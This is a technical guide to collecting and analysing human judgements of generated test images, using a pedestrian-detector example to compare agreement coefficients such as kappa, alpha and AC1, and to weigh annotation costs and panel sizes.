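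*BayesPath* (2026), a system that examines tissue slides, applies a different correction. Its software labels each slide several times from different views, and a version of the Dawid-Skene model raises the probability of each vote to the power $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of votes, so that all the votes on a slide count as one observation. This correction would be too strong for a panel, because votes from three people are more independent than three votes from one program, but a milder discount would stop the model from treating a 3-0 vote as nearly certain.

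Gold images add information that the votes lack. *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of labelled video clips, uses the Dawid-Skene model to combine its annotators' answers, but fixes the labels of a trusted subset in advance. It also uses each annotator's errors on that subset to initialize that annotator's confusion matrix. In the pedestrian example, the foggy lampposts in the gold set would show whether the whole panel tends to mistake them for people. The tester would still have to inspect the other foggy images, because a confusion matrix gives only an average over all kinds of image.

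With three annotators and 200 images, the model probably isn't worth using to decide individual verdicts. If the annotators are equally good, the model with a 50% cutoff gives every image in the example the same verdict as majority rule. The model is more useful with a large group of annotators of uneven quality, some of whom accept almost everything.

### Keeping the full distribution of answers

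The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that every image has one true class and that anyone who answers differently is mistaken. This is reasonable for an image of a lamppost in fog, but not for one of a child on a scooter if the codebook doesn't cover scooters. One annotator may then tick "A pedestrian" and another may not, without either making an error.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tests the assumption on two collections of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, each with more than 50 ratings per conversation. The model treated legitimate minority disagreement as annotator incompetence and moved nearly all the probability to the answer "unsafe". In one collection, nearly every annotator had rated every conversation, so the researchers could check whether missing ratings caused this. People disagree more about what is unsafe than about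 whether a street contains a pedestrian, but images near the boundary between two classes may well produce similar disagreements.

A tester can preserve this information by publishing the number of images with each vote count or, better, every annotator's answer for every image. For the pedestrian images, a reader can use the four counts (140, 30, 18 and 12) to apply majority rule, unanimity or discarding and see how much the result depends on the choice, which isn't possible from "85% genuine" alone.

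"Cannot tell" and "unsure" answers should also be counted separately, because grouping them under "anything else" hides them. Weissl and colleagues report an ambiguity score, the share of generated images where people could not decide whether the original class was still there.

Engineers still need a verdict, because they either investigate an image as a failure or they don't. The tester should choose the rule before anyone sees the votes, because they might otherwise pick the one that gives the percentage they prefer. For the 200 street images, a workable rule is to accept those with three votes, dismiss those with none and send the 48 with split votes to an adjudicator, who may also leave an image undecided. The tester keeps undecided images in the total of 200 and reports them on a separate line.

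## Measuring agreement between annotators

The three annotators split on 48 of the 200 street images, so a different panel might well have reached different verdicts. The simplest measure of how consistently people answer is percent agreement. Most other measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, but they define chance differently, and their values for the pedestrian votes range from 0.43 to 0.78.

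### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

Percent agreement can mean the share of images on which the whole panel agreed. For the pedestrian images, this was 152 of 200, or 76%. That share falls as the panel grows, because each extra person might disagree with the others.

Mean pairwise agreement avoids this problem. It is the chance that two randomly chosen members of the panel gave the same answer about an image. An image with a 3-0 vote contains three pairs of annotators, and all of them agree. With a 2-1 vote, only one pair in three agrees. For the pedestrian images this gives

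$$P_o = \frac{152 \times 1 + 48 \times \tfrac13}{200} = 0.84.$$

Chance could account for much of the 0.84 agreement, because 498 of the 600 votes (83%) were for "pedestrian". If the annotators had each ticked "A pedestrian" at random 83% of the time, without looking at the pictures, two of them would still have agreed on about 0.83² + 0.17², or 72%, of the images.

Chance-corrected coefficients therefore have the form

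$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the annotators exceeded chance, and the denominator is how far they could have exceeded it. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

### Four coefficients and what they count as chance

Cohen's kappa is for two fixed annotators who both judge every image. If annotator 1 gives answer $c$ on a share $p_{1c}$ of the images and annotator 2 on a share $p_{2c}$, then

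$$P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}.$$

Chance here means that both people keep their own habits, such as ticking "A pedestrian" often, but answer independently of each other.

Fleiss' kappa is for panels of any size whose members are interchangeable. It uses the pairwise agreement above and pools everybody's answers. If $\bar p_c$ is the share of all votes for answer $c$,

$$P_e = \sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}.$$

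For the pedestrian images, $P_e$ is 0.718 and kappa is (0.84 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) = 0.43. This coefficient suits online studies in which different people judge different images, such as Riccio and Tonella's, as long as every image has the same number of answers.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against calling the pooled version Cohen's kappa. The two values differ when annotators have different habits, because pooling counts that difference as disagreement. For a fixed panel of three, a tester who knows who cast each vote can calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators and take the average. Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) attributes this method to Conger. The method won't work for the pedestrian images because only their vote counts are known.

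Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two answers about the same image, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn from the whole collection, whatever image they belong to. If the answers have no order, two different answers count as 1 and two identical ones as 0. For the pedestrian images,

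$$D_o = 0.16, \qquad D_e = \frac{2 \times 498 \times 102}{600 \times 599} = 0.283, \qquad \alpha = 0.43.$$

Alpha matches Fleiss' kappa to two decimals because the two calculate chance agreement in nearly the same way. Alpha is more flexible because it can handle missing answers and several kinds of scale, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. If one of the three annotators skips an image, the other two answers still count. Alpha excludes an image only if it has fewer than two answers.

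On an ordered scale, alpha can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. If a tester codes the realism answers "yes", "mostly" and "clearly not" as 1, 2 and 3 and uses squared differences, a disagreement between "yes" and "clearly not" counts four times as much as one between "yes" and "mostly".

In *DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026), five annotators rated how well generated images advertised products. All five gave the same overall score in only 42% of cases, but the version of alpha for ordered scales was 0.92. Scores from pairs of annotators differed by an average of just 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact agreement alone would have greatly understated how consistent the annotators were.

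Gwet's AC1 rests on another idea of chance. Gwet assumes that annotators know the right answer on some images and flip a fair coin on the rest. When at least one of two annotators is flipping a coin, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers are divided. With two possible answers and a share $p$ of votes for one of them, the estimate is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone always gives the same answer. Half of this is the chance agreement:

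$$P_e = 2p(1-p).$$

For the pedestrian images, $P_e$ is 0.282 and AC1 is 0.78.

| Measure | Suitable design | What chance means | Pedestrian images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | Any | No correction | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two fixed annotators | Each answers independently at their own usual rates | Not available without individual votes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Same number of interchangeable annotators per image | All answer independently at the pooled rates | 0.43 |
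| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing answers or ordered scales | Answers are shuffled among the images | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more annotators, unordered answers | Some answers are coin flips | 0.78 |

### The prevalence effect

Suppose the same panel judges 200 images from a worse generator, and the votes are 3-0 on 76 images, 2-1 on 24, 1-2 on 24 and 0-3 on 76. The panel is again unanimous on 152 images, so pairwise agreement is still 0.84. But only half the votes are for "pedestrian", which lowers the chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa to 0.50 and raises kappa from 0.43 to 0.68.

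Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa, now known as the kappa paradox, in 1990. Prevalence, the share of cases in the more common class, causes it. Gwet derived a formula for how kappa changes with prevalence when annotators are equally accurate on both classes and err independently. The kappa values below apply this formula to two annotators who are right 90% of the time, and the AC1 values follow from the same assumptions.

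| Images that show a pedestrian | Pairwise agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The annotators are equally good in every row. A generator that preserves its labels more often will therefore tend to produce a lower kappa, which a tester could mistake for careless judging. This matters in practice because many generators produce mostly valid images. In Riccio and Tonella's study, several tools had validity rates of 99% or 100%. *ragR* (2026) points out that if both annotators give every image the same label, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

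Alpha can also be low on rating scales when nearly all the ratings are close together. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.04 for ratings of how coherent some written justifications were, even though 92% of the pairs of averaged ratings were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. The texts were so similar in quality that small differences between annotators were as large as the differences between texts.

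### The dispute over AC1

Gwet proposed AC1 to remedy the paradox, which he illustrated with a table of 125 cases. Two annotators both answered "+" on 118 cases, disagreed on seven and never agreed on a "−". They agreed 94% of the time, but the pooled kappa was −0.03. Gwet considers this kappa value absurd because anyone would expect such annotators to be reliable. AC1 for the same table is 0.94.

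Many researchers have adopted this argument. *AnyGroundBench* (2026) uses AC1 because annotators judged most of its items acceptable. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85 for a question that people answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa.

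Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the coefficients in an experiment where more than 300 people compared the lengths of two to eight bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how often people had agreed by guessing. Anyone who guessed was choosing between the two longest bars, so two guessers would agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one. They therefore estimated chance agreement as twice the rate of agreement on wrong answers, and called the remaining agreement true reliability.

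The answers were assembled into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each, which varied in difficulty, number of bars and how lopsided the correct answers were. Percent agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa and alpha. In the most lopsided sessions, true reliability averaged 0.53, AC1 averaged 0.62 and Cohen's kappa only 0.04.

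AC1 was less accurate than kappa on the hardest comparisons, where the bars differed by one pixel. People agreed 52% of the time, but true reliability was 0.14. AC1 averaged 0.39 and kappa averaged 0.02.

Vach and Gerke (2023) argue against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that $2p(1-p)$ is the probability that two independent annotators with the same habits will disagree. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement, which falls as the answers become more lopsided. For the pedestrian images, the expected agreement is 0.72 and the expected disagreement is 0.28.

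In their example, two annotators each answer "positive" on 90% of cases and never agree on a negative one. They agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also stay above zero when annotators ignore the images. Three annotators who ticked "A pedestrian" at random 83% of the time would have an expected AC1 of about 0.61.

AC1 can also depend on the number of answers offered. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives its chance agreement for $K$ possible answers as

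$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k(1-\bar p_k).$$

If a tester added five answer options that nobody chose, AC1 for the pedestrian images would rise from 0.78 to 0.83, but Fleiss' kappa would stay the same.

Gwet showed mathematically that AC1 is less biased than its competitors when prevalence is extreme. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because Gwet defined the true value within the model used to derive AC1. A similar objection weakens the bar experiment, because Zhao and colleagues measured how much agreement didn't come from guessing, whereas kappa measures how well annotators' answers distinguish one case from another. Also, people guessing between two similar bars choose almost as if they were flipping a coin, but a bored annotator looking at street images is more likely to tick the usual answer, and AC1 wrongly counts the resulting agreement as knowledge.

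An example in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) shows why neither coefficient is enough. One annotator chose the common answer every time, and kappa fell to 0. That zero is informative because someone who always gives the same answer gives no evidence that they can spot exceptions, although the paper calls the result a distortion caused by prevalence. The zero doesn't show that the annotator was careless, since the sample may have contained hardly any exceptions.

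A tester of generated images needs to know whether the panel can recognise the bad ones, and AC1 can hide a failure to do so. It is more useful to report agreement separately for each answer. When one annotator voted "pedestrian", another panel member agreed 90% of the time:

$$\frac{140 \times 3 \times 2 + 30 \times 2 \times 1}{498 \times 2} = 0.90.$$

When one voted "anything else", the corresponding figure was 53%. By chance the two figures would have been 83% and 17%. The panel was therefore better than chance at recognising images without a pedestrian, but a single vote against an image was weak evidence. A reader can't learn this from either 0.43 or 0.78. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, notes that some studies now report AC1 alongside kappa. Reporting both is harmless as long as the tester also publishes the vote counts.

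### The labels "fair" and "substantial"

Researchers often translate a coefficient into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists its bands. Values of zero or less are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline.

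The same panel can get different kappa labels without judging any better or worse. Its kappa is 0.43 ("moderate") on the pedestrian images and 0.68 ("substantial") on the balanced set, although pairwise agreement is 0.84 in both. For the same reason, the kappa of 0.69 that Ghobari and colleagues reported for power-line images doesn't show that their annotators were better than the pedestrian panel.

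The labels are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) applied them to AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, an influential paper that Gwet co-wrote. *AnyGroundBench* does the same, describing an AC1 of 0.88 as substantial to near-perfect. Vach and Gerke reject this practice, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

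The labels also change from paper to paper. *CroissantMiner* (2026) attributes a scale to Landis and Koch in which "fair" starts at 0.4 and "substantial" at 0.8, each one band higher than in the original. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 acceptable and those above 0.8 strong, without giving a reason. Zhao and colleagues mention 0.67 and 0.80 as benchmarks that some authorities recommend.

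The agreement a tester needs depends on how the annotators' answers will be used, so no fixed threshold can suit every purpose. An average over thousands of images may be informative even if individual annotators are unreliable, but dismissing one dangerous failure requires much stronger evidence. A tester who wants a threshold can base it on the claim the answers need to support, for instance by checking how far disagreement could shift the estimated number of genuine failures.

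### Confidence intervals and separate results

A coefficient calculated from 200 images is an estimate, and the bootstrap is the usual way to show its uncertainty. A program draws 200 images at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each image's votes together and recalculates the coefficient. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. If several images came from the same starting image, the program should draw them as a group, because they are likely to share problems.

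For the pedestrian images, a standard approximation to this procedure gives intervals of about 0.31 to 0.55 for Fleiss' kappa, 0.71 to 0.84 for AC1, and 0.80 to 0.88 for pairwise agreement. Kappa is so uncertain largely because it depends on the 12 images that received no votes. If six of them had received three votes, pairwise agreement would have stayed at 0.84, but kappa would have dropped to 0.34.

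Some statistics packages calculate confidence intervals from a variance formula that Fleiss developed. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, argues that this formula is invalid for this purpose and that researchers systematically misuse it. A tester should therefore check which method the software uses.

Resampling the images doesn't show how much the result depends on who is on the panel. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* checks this by leaving out one annotator at a time, and its alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581. With three annotators, the tester can at least compare the three pairs, since a single average would hide it if Anna and Ben agreed far more often with each other than with Carla.

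Agreement can also vary between kinds of images. In *AnyGroundBench*, two people checking the quality of video annotations agreed on 95% of sports items but only 83% of surgery items. For street scenes, a tester could report agreement for daylight and dusk separately. When annotators choose from several classes, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating a kappa for each class as well as an overall one, because a good overall value can hide a class that people cannot recognise.

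Agreement also needs to be calculated separately for each generator, because pooling the results can produce a high kappa even when annotators agree no more than chance would predict on either generator's images. Suppose annotators accept 95% of one generator's images and 5% of another's, but their answers are independent within each generator. Kappa is then 0 for each generator. If the tester combines equal numbers of images from both, pairwise agreement is 0.905, half the answers are positive, and kappa is 0.81. This pooled kappa reflects agreement about which generator is better, not about which of its images are good.

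To compare agreement on two generators, the tester can bootstrap the difference. *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, a study in which listeners marked speech errors, did this for two experimental conditions. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs of samples, one from each condition, and calculated the difference in AC1 for each pair. A difference in kappa between generators may still come from prevalence, so the tester should also compare the vote counts.

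### What a kappa of 0.336 allows one to conclude

Weissl and colleagues' evaluation of HyNeA, their diffusion-based generator, shows how much a study can establish even when agreement between annotators is low. They compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which blends latent points, and GIFTbench, the diffusion-model search developed by Maryam and colleagues. The images came from ten ImageNet classes, including teddy bears, pizza and several kinds of shark.

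The researchers made two batches of 22 pictures, each with ten from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, which supported only teddy bears and pizza. They assigned annotators to a batch at random and included one attention check. For each picture, annotators said whether the original class was present and rated the realism from 1 to 5. The batches received 11 and 9 valid responses. The table shows realism rescaled from 0 to 1.

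| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Label preservation | 0.787 | 0.287 | 0.463 |
| Realism | 0.750 | 0.388 | 0.438 |
| "Unsure" answers | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Weissl and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336 ± 0.053, which they describe as fair agreement. They don't say whether ±0.053 is a margin of error or the spread between the batches. It is also unclear whether kappa measures agreement on the class question or on the realism ratings.

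The label-preservation scores match the answer counts if each "unsure" counts as half a "yes". HyNeA received 155 "yes" and five "unsure" answers out of 200, Mimicry 50 and 15 out of 200, and GIFTbench 17 and three out of 40. The ±0.401 beside HyNeA's score is consistent with the standard deviation of individual answers. A reader who mistook it for a margin of error would wrongly conclude that the study had shown almost nothing.

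Low agreement between individuals matters less for averages, because many of their differences cancel out. If a single annotator's reliability is $\kappa$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of $k$ annotators as

$$\frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}.$$

If ten annotators have a kappa of 0.336, the average of their ratings has a reliability of about 0.83. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* found a similar improvement, from 0.571 for one annotator to 0.802 for the panel's average. For the three pedestrian annotators, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.70.

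The comparison with Mimicry is therefore convincing despite the low kappa. Everyone judged both tools' images, so careless answers would more likely have narrowed the gap than created it. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance in which pictures were chosen. In the worst case, all annotators would give the same answer on each picture, leaving only 20 independent results per tool. Even then, the gap of 50 percentage points would be more than three times its standard error.

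The comparison with GIFTbench is much weaker because it rests on four pictures. In the same worst case, the standard error of GIFTbench's score would be about 25 points, against a gap of 32. Weissl and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.0088). Four pictures can't produce a p-value that small in this test, so they must have treated answers or annotators as the independent units. The result may show that other annotators would have preferred HyNeA on these pictures, but it doesn't show that HyNeA would win on other pictures. The tools' scores also cover different classes.

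Kappa is even less informative about single pictures. In a study with an overall kappa of 0.336, annotators could vote nine to one that one shark is still recognisable, which is good evidence that it is, and split five to five on another, which leaves the question open. Telling these cases apart requires the vote counts for each picture.

The pooled kappa may also overstate how well people agreed about individual pictures. If kappa refers to the question about the class and the two batches were similar, the three tools' different acceptance rates alone would produce a kappa of about 0.21, even if people agreed no more than chance about which of a tool's pictures had kept their class. After allowing for the differences between the tools, the remaining agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.16. The study supports ranking HyNeA above Mimicry, but using one annotator's answers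 to select HyNeA's genuine failures would be risky.

### Why annotators disagree

Weissl and colleagues note that low agreement can come from poor responses or from images that are hard to interpret. A vague question can also cause it. These causes call for different remedies, and kappa alone can't distinguish them. A tester can learn more by checking answers on the gold images and by showing some images twice, far enough apart that annotators are unlikely to remember their earlier answers.

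| Cause | Gold images | Pictures shown twice | Where the disagreements occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless annotator | Errors even on easy ones | Answers often change | On all kinds of images, usually involving the same person |
| Vague question | Few errors on clear cases | Each person repeats the same answer | On one kind of content, such as people on scooters |
| Ambiguous images | Few errors on clear cases | Answers change on the doubtful images | On particular images, between different people each time |

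Carelessness is common enough to check first. In another part of the HyNeA study, where people rated pictures produced with different settings, only 71.6% of responses were valid. Replacing a careless annotator should raise agreement. If leaving out each person in turn makes little difference to agreement, as in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one bad annotator is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

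When the question is vague, careful people can disagree consistently because each applies a different definition. The clicks on the 48 split pedestrian images can help identify such cases. If two annotators clicked on someone riding a scooter and the third ticked only "A cyclist or motorcyclist", all three probably saw the same thing but disagreed because the definition was unclear.

Better annotators and a clearer question won't remove disagreement about an ambiguous image. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted to generate images that experts would find hard to tell from real ones. They trained a generative model on photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and mixed 100 of its images with 100 real ones. Two dermatologists, both co-authors, independently labelled each image as real or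 synthetic.

One annotator was right on 71% of the images and the other on 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Cohen's kappa between them was only 0.173. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because both did significantly better than chance and the question was clear. An imbalance between real and generated images can't explain the low kappa either, since half were real. Lin and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign that the real and generated images were hard to tell apart.

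But part of the disagreement came from how readily each dermatologist called an image synthetic. The first recognised 91 of the 100 synthetic images but also called 49 real ones synthetic. The second recognised only 54 synthetic images and called 30 real ones synthetic. The first therefore answered "real" for 30% of all images and the second for 58%.

Kappa and these rates imply that the two annotators agreed on about 56% of the images, against 47% expected by chance. Even if both had ranked the images identically from least to most convincing, their different cut-offs would have limited agreement to 72% and kappa to 0.47. Fleiss' formula, which pools their answers, would have given a kappa of about 0.11 instead of 0.173. Having them rate how real each image looked would have helped separate differences in judgment from differences in caution.

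A tester should calculate agreement separately for each question, because people who disagree about an image's realism may still agree about what it shows. The dermatologists were not asked whether the synthetic images showed melanoma, and they might have agreed far more often on that question.

### High agreement does not prove correctness

Annotators can also agree because they are all wrong. Under Gwet's assumptions, two annotators who are each right with probability $a$ agree with probability

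$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

The probability of agreement is 0.82 for two people who are each right 90% of the time, and also for two who are each right only 10% of the time. Few people would be wrong that often on ordinary photographs, but a bad instruction could cause this for one kind of image. If the codebook wrongly told annotators to count cyclists as pedestrians, they could agree perfectly about every cyclist. Kappa would be 1, and the tester would accept images that didn't support the claim.

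Shared mistakes, such as a whole panel taking a foggy lamppost for a person, also raise agreement, so gold images are still needed even when kappa is high.

High agreement can also hide that annotators are measuring the wrong thing. In the study by Su and colleagues, annotators used a written rubric to score how likely each advertisement was to attract clicks, and they agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.92. This shows that trained people applied the rubric consistently, but only click data could show whether the rubric predicts clicks.

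## How many judgements to buy and what they cost

The three annotators made 600 judgements on the 200 pedestrian images. At five seconds each, that is 50 minutes of work, or $10 at $12 an hour. A tester could afford many more judgements at this price, but most of the total cost comes from other things, and for some conclusions extra judgements on the same images hardly help.

### Pay, fees and unusable answers

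Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and sets a minimum of $8. Prolific adds a fee of 42.857% for companies and a third for universities and non-profits, so $10 in pay costs $14.29 or $13.33 before tax. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* gives the same minimum but recommends $10. Prolific advises paying data annotators more than other participants. It also warns that performance bonuses can make people anxious about their pay and lead to cheating, which is a reason not to pay per correct gold image.

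Prolific doesn't charge for participants who drop out or run out of time, but those who fail a tester's own screening questions receive a small payment. Careless answers can cost more. In one of the studies by Weissl and colleagues, only 71.6% of responses were valid. At that rate, a tester who paid for every completed response would pay 1.4 times as much for each valid one, and the company's $14.29 would become about $20.

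Older studies had lower fees. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists a fee of 20% of the reward, another 20% for tasks with ten or more annotators, and a minimum fee of one cent per answer. A five-second judgement at $12 an hour earns 1.7 cents, so the minimum fee would have added 60% if each image had been a separate task. Grouping images into surveys avoided this extra cost. With the platform closed, those prices are only useful for interpreting past budgets. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), its workers are also no longer available through Amazon's labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth.

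### How long a judgement takes

Five seconds is a guess, and published figures vary widely. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for each survey of 22 pictures, or 9 cents per picture. At $12 an hour, $2 pays for ten minutes, which is 27 seconds for each picture and its two questions. They budgeted about $250 for all human judgements.

Professional annotators can be much faster. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than a million answers about people photographed from cars. A labelling company cut 32,741 small pictures, each showing one person or object, out of street scenes and asked six yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it was a human being, a poster or a mannequin. An answer took 0.9 seconds on average, but with six questions and at least five annotators per question, each picture needed about 28 seconds of work and the whole collection about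 259 hours.

A tester can't assume that speed for the pedestrian images. To reach it, somebody would first have to find the person and draw a box around them. The annotators in the running example have to search a whole street, choose from seven answers, click on the pedestrian and then rate the realism. Timing a few people on 20 practice images would give a better estimate than any of these studies.

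### The rest of the bill

The budget below assumes a company recruits the panel through Prolific and pays $60 an hour for its own staff and for the expert who reviews disputed images. All the figures except Prolific's fee and recommended pay are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the 200 candidate failures | 600 judgements, 5 seconds each | $10 |
| Judging gold images and other street scenes | 300 judgements, 5 seconds each | $5 |
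| Calibration, annotators' time | 3 people, 2 hours each | $72 |
| Platform fee | 42.857% of the above | $37 |
| Calibration, tester's time | 2 hours | $120 |
| Making 40 gold images | 5 minutes each | $200 |
| Expert review | 78 images, 30 seconds each | $39 |
| **Total** | | **$483** |

The 600 judgements account for 2% of the total. For every dollar the company spends on the panel and the platform, it spends almost three on its own staff and the expert. *Reducing the Cost of Test Data Labelling for Deep-Learning Systems* (Wu, 2024) cites a market estimate that companies spend two dollars internally for each dollar of outsourced labelling, so the proportion isn't unusual.

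Much of the budget is fixed. With ten times as many candidate failures and other street scenes, but the same calibration and gold images, the total would roughly double, to about $1,030, and the cost per candidate failure would fall from $2.42 to 51 cents. Expert review would then be the largest item, at $390. The three hours of training in the power-line study made sense for thousands of images, but would take far longer than judging 200.

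### When another annotator is worth paying for

Extra annotators are most useful when someone will act on each verdict. Liao and colleagues look for the smallest odd number of annotators $n$ that keeps the chance of a wrong majority below a tolerance $\epsilon$. If each annotator errs independently with probability $\phi$, the condition is

$$\Pr\left(S_n \ge \lceil n/2 \rceil\right) \le \epsilon, \qquad S_n \sim \text{Binomial}(n,\phi).$$

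The formula gives these chances of a wrong majority:

| Annotators | Each errs on 10% | Each errs on 20% | Each errs on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 7.8% |

If the majority vote can be wrong on at most 5% of images, three annotators are enough when each errs on 10% of images, but seven are needed at 20%, and even eleven are too few at 30%. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used the same calculation and concluded that going from three annotators to eleven brings little benefit when each is right 90% of the time.

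They also showed that a panel can do worse than its best member. If three annotators are right with probabilities $p-d$, $p$ and $p+d$, the majority is right with probability

$$-2p^3 + 2pd^2 + 3p^2 - d^2.$$

If three annotators are right 75%, 80% and 85% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If they are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the majority vote is right 91% of the time, and the tester would do better to rely on the best annotator alone. The tester can use gold images to detect such differences in accuracy before paying for a larger panel.

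For the pedestrian images, two more annotators would add 400 judgements and cost $6.67 before fees and training. If 160 images are genuine failures and each annotator independently errs on 10%, the larger panel would wrongly dismiss one or two of them on average, instead of four or five. With the shared errors described earlier, it would prevent only about one wrong dismissal. Finding even one real fault in a pedestrian detector is worth far more than $6.67, so the price of judgements is a poor reason to keep a panel small. Training the extra annotators costs more, at $34 each including the fee.

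### More images or more annotators

A tester who wants to know what share of a generator's candidate failures are genuine has a different problem. With majority rule the share is 85%, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} = 0.049,$$

or about five percentage points in either direction. Even an infallible panel would leave this margin almost unchanged, because it comes from which 200 images the generator happened to produce. The margin matters only for claims about the generator's other images. If the claim is that these particular 200 images contain 170 genuine failures, only the panel's mistakes matter. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 544 images.

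The votes show how to divide a fixed budget. Let $\sigma_b^2$ measure how much the chance of a "pedestrian" vote varies between images, and $\sigma_w^2$ how much votes on the same image vary. With $N$ images and $k$ annotators per image, the average share of "pedestrian" votes has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}{N}}.$$

The two values are about 0.061 and 0.080 in the running example. Adding annotators reduces only the second, while adding images reduces both.

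| Images | Annotators per image | Judgements | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5 | 600 | ±5.0 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | ±4.1 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | ±3.6 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | ±3.0 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±3.4 |

One vote on each of 600 images therefore gives a more precise average than any number of votes on 200. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don’t Label Twice* that the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels is to buy one label each for as many samples as possible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports an experiment in which single ratings of $n$ documents consistently gave more stable system rankings than double ratings of half as many.

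*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few people's answers predict those of the rest of the panel. On three collections of emotion labels, a second additional vote on an item improved the predictions only 32 to 38% as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14.

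*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It found that 1,000 judgements or fewer could be enough for a reproducible evaluation, but the cheapest design almost always had more than ten annotators per item. The results differ because the study aimed to account for disagreement between people, and the best design depended on how sensitive the measure was to the full distribution of answers. A tester needs many votes per image to report how often people are divided over an image, but not to report a single overall rate.

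Single votes have a drawback, though. More images reduce random variation but not systematic mistakes. If annotators accept a third of the images without a pedestrian, they will do so in a sample of any size. The tester can estimate these error rates by giving a random subset of images to the full panel, and then correct the overall rate. In the running example, the model with equally good annotators put the chance of a "pedestrian" vote at 95% if there is one and 32% if there isn't. The corrected share of genuine failures is

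$$\frac{0.83-0.32}{0.95-0.32} = 0.81.$$

With 600 single votes, dividing by 0.63 also widens the margin of error from 3.0 points to 4.8, and uncertainty about the error rates widens it further.

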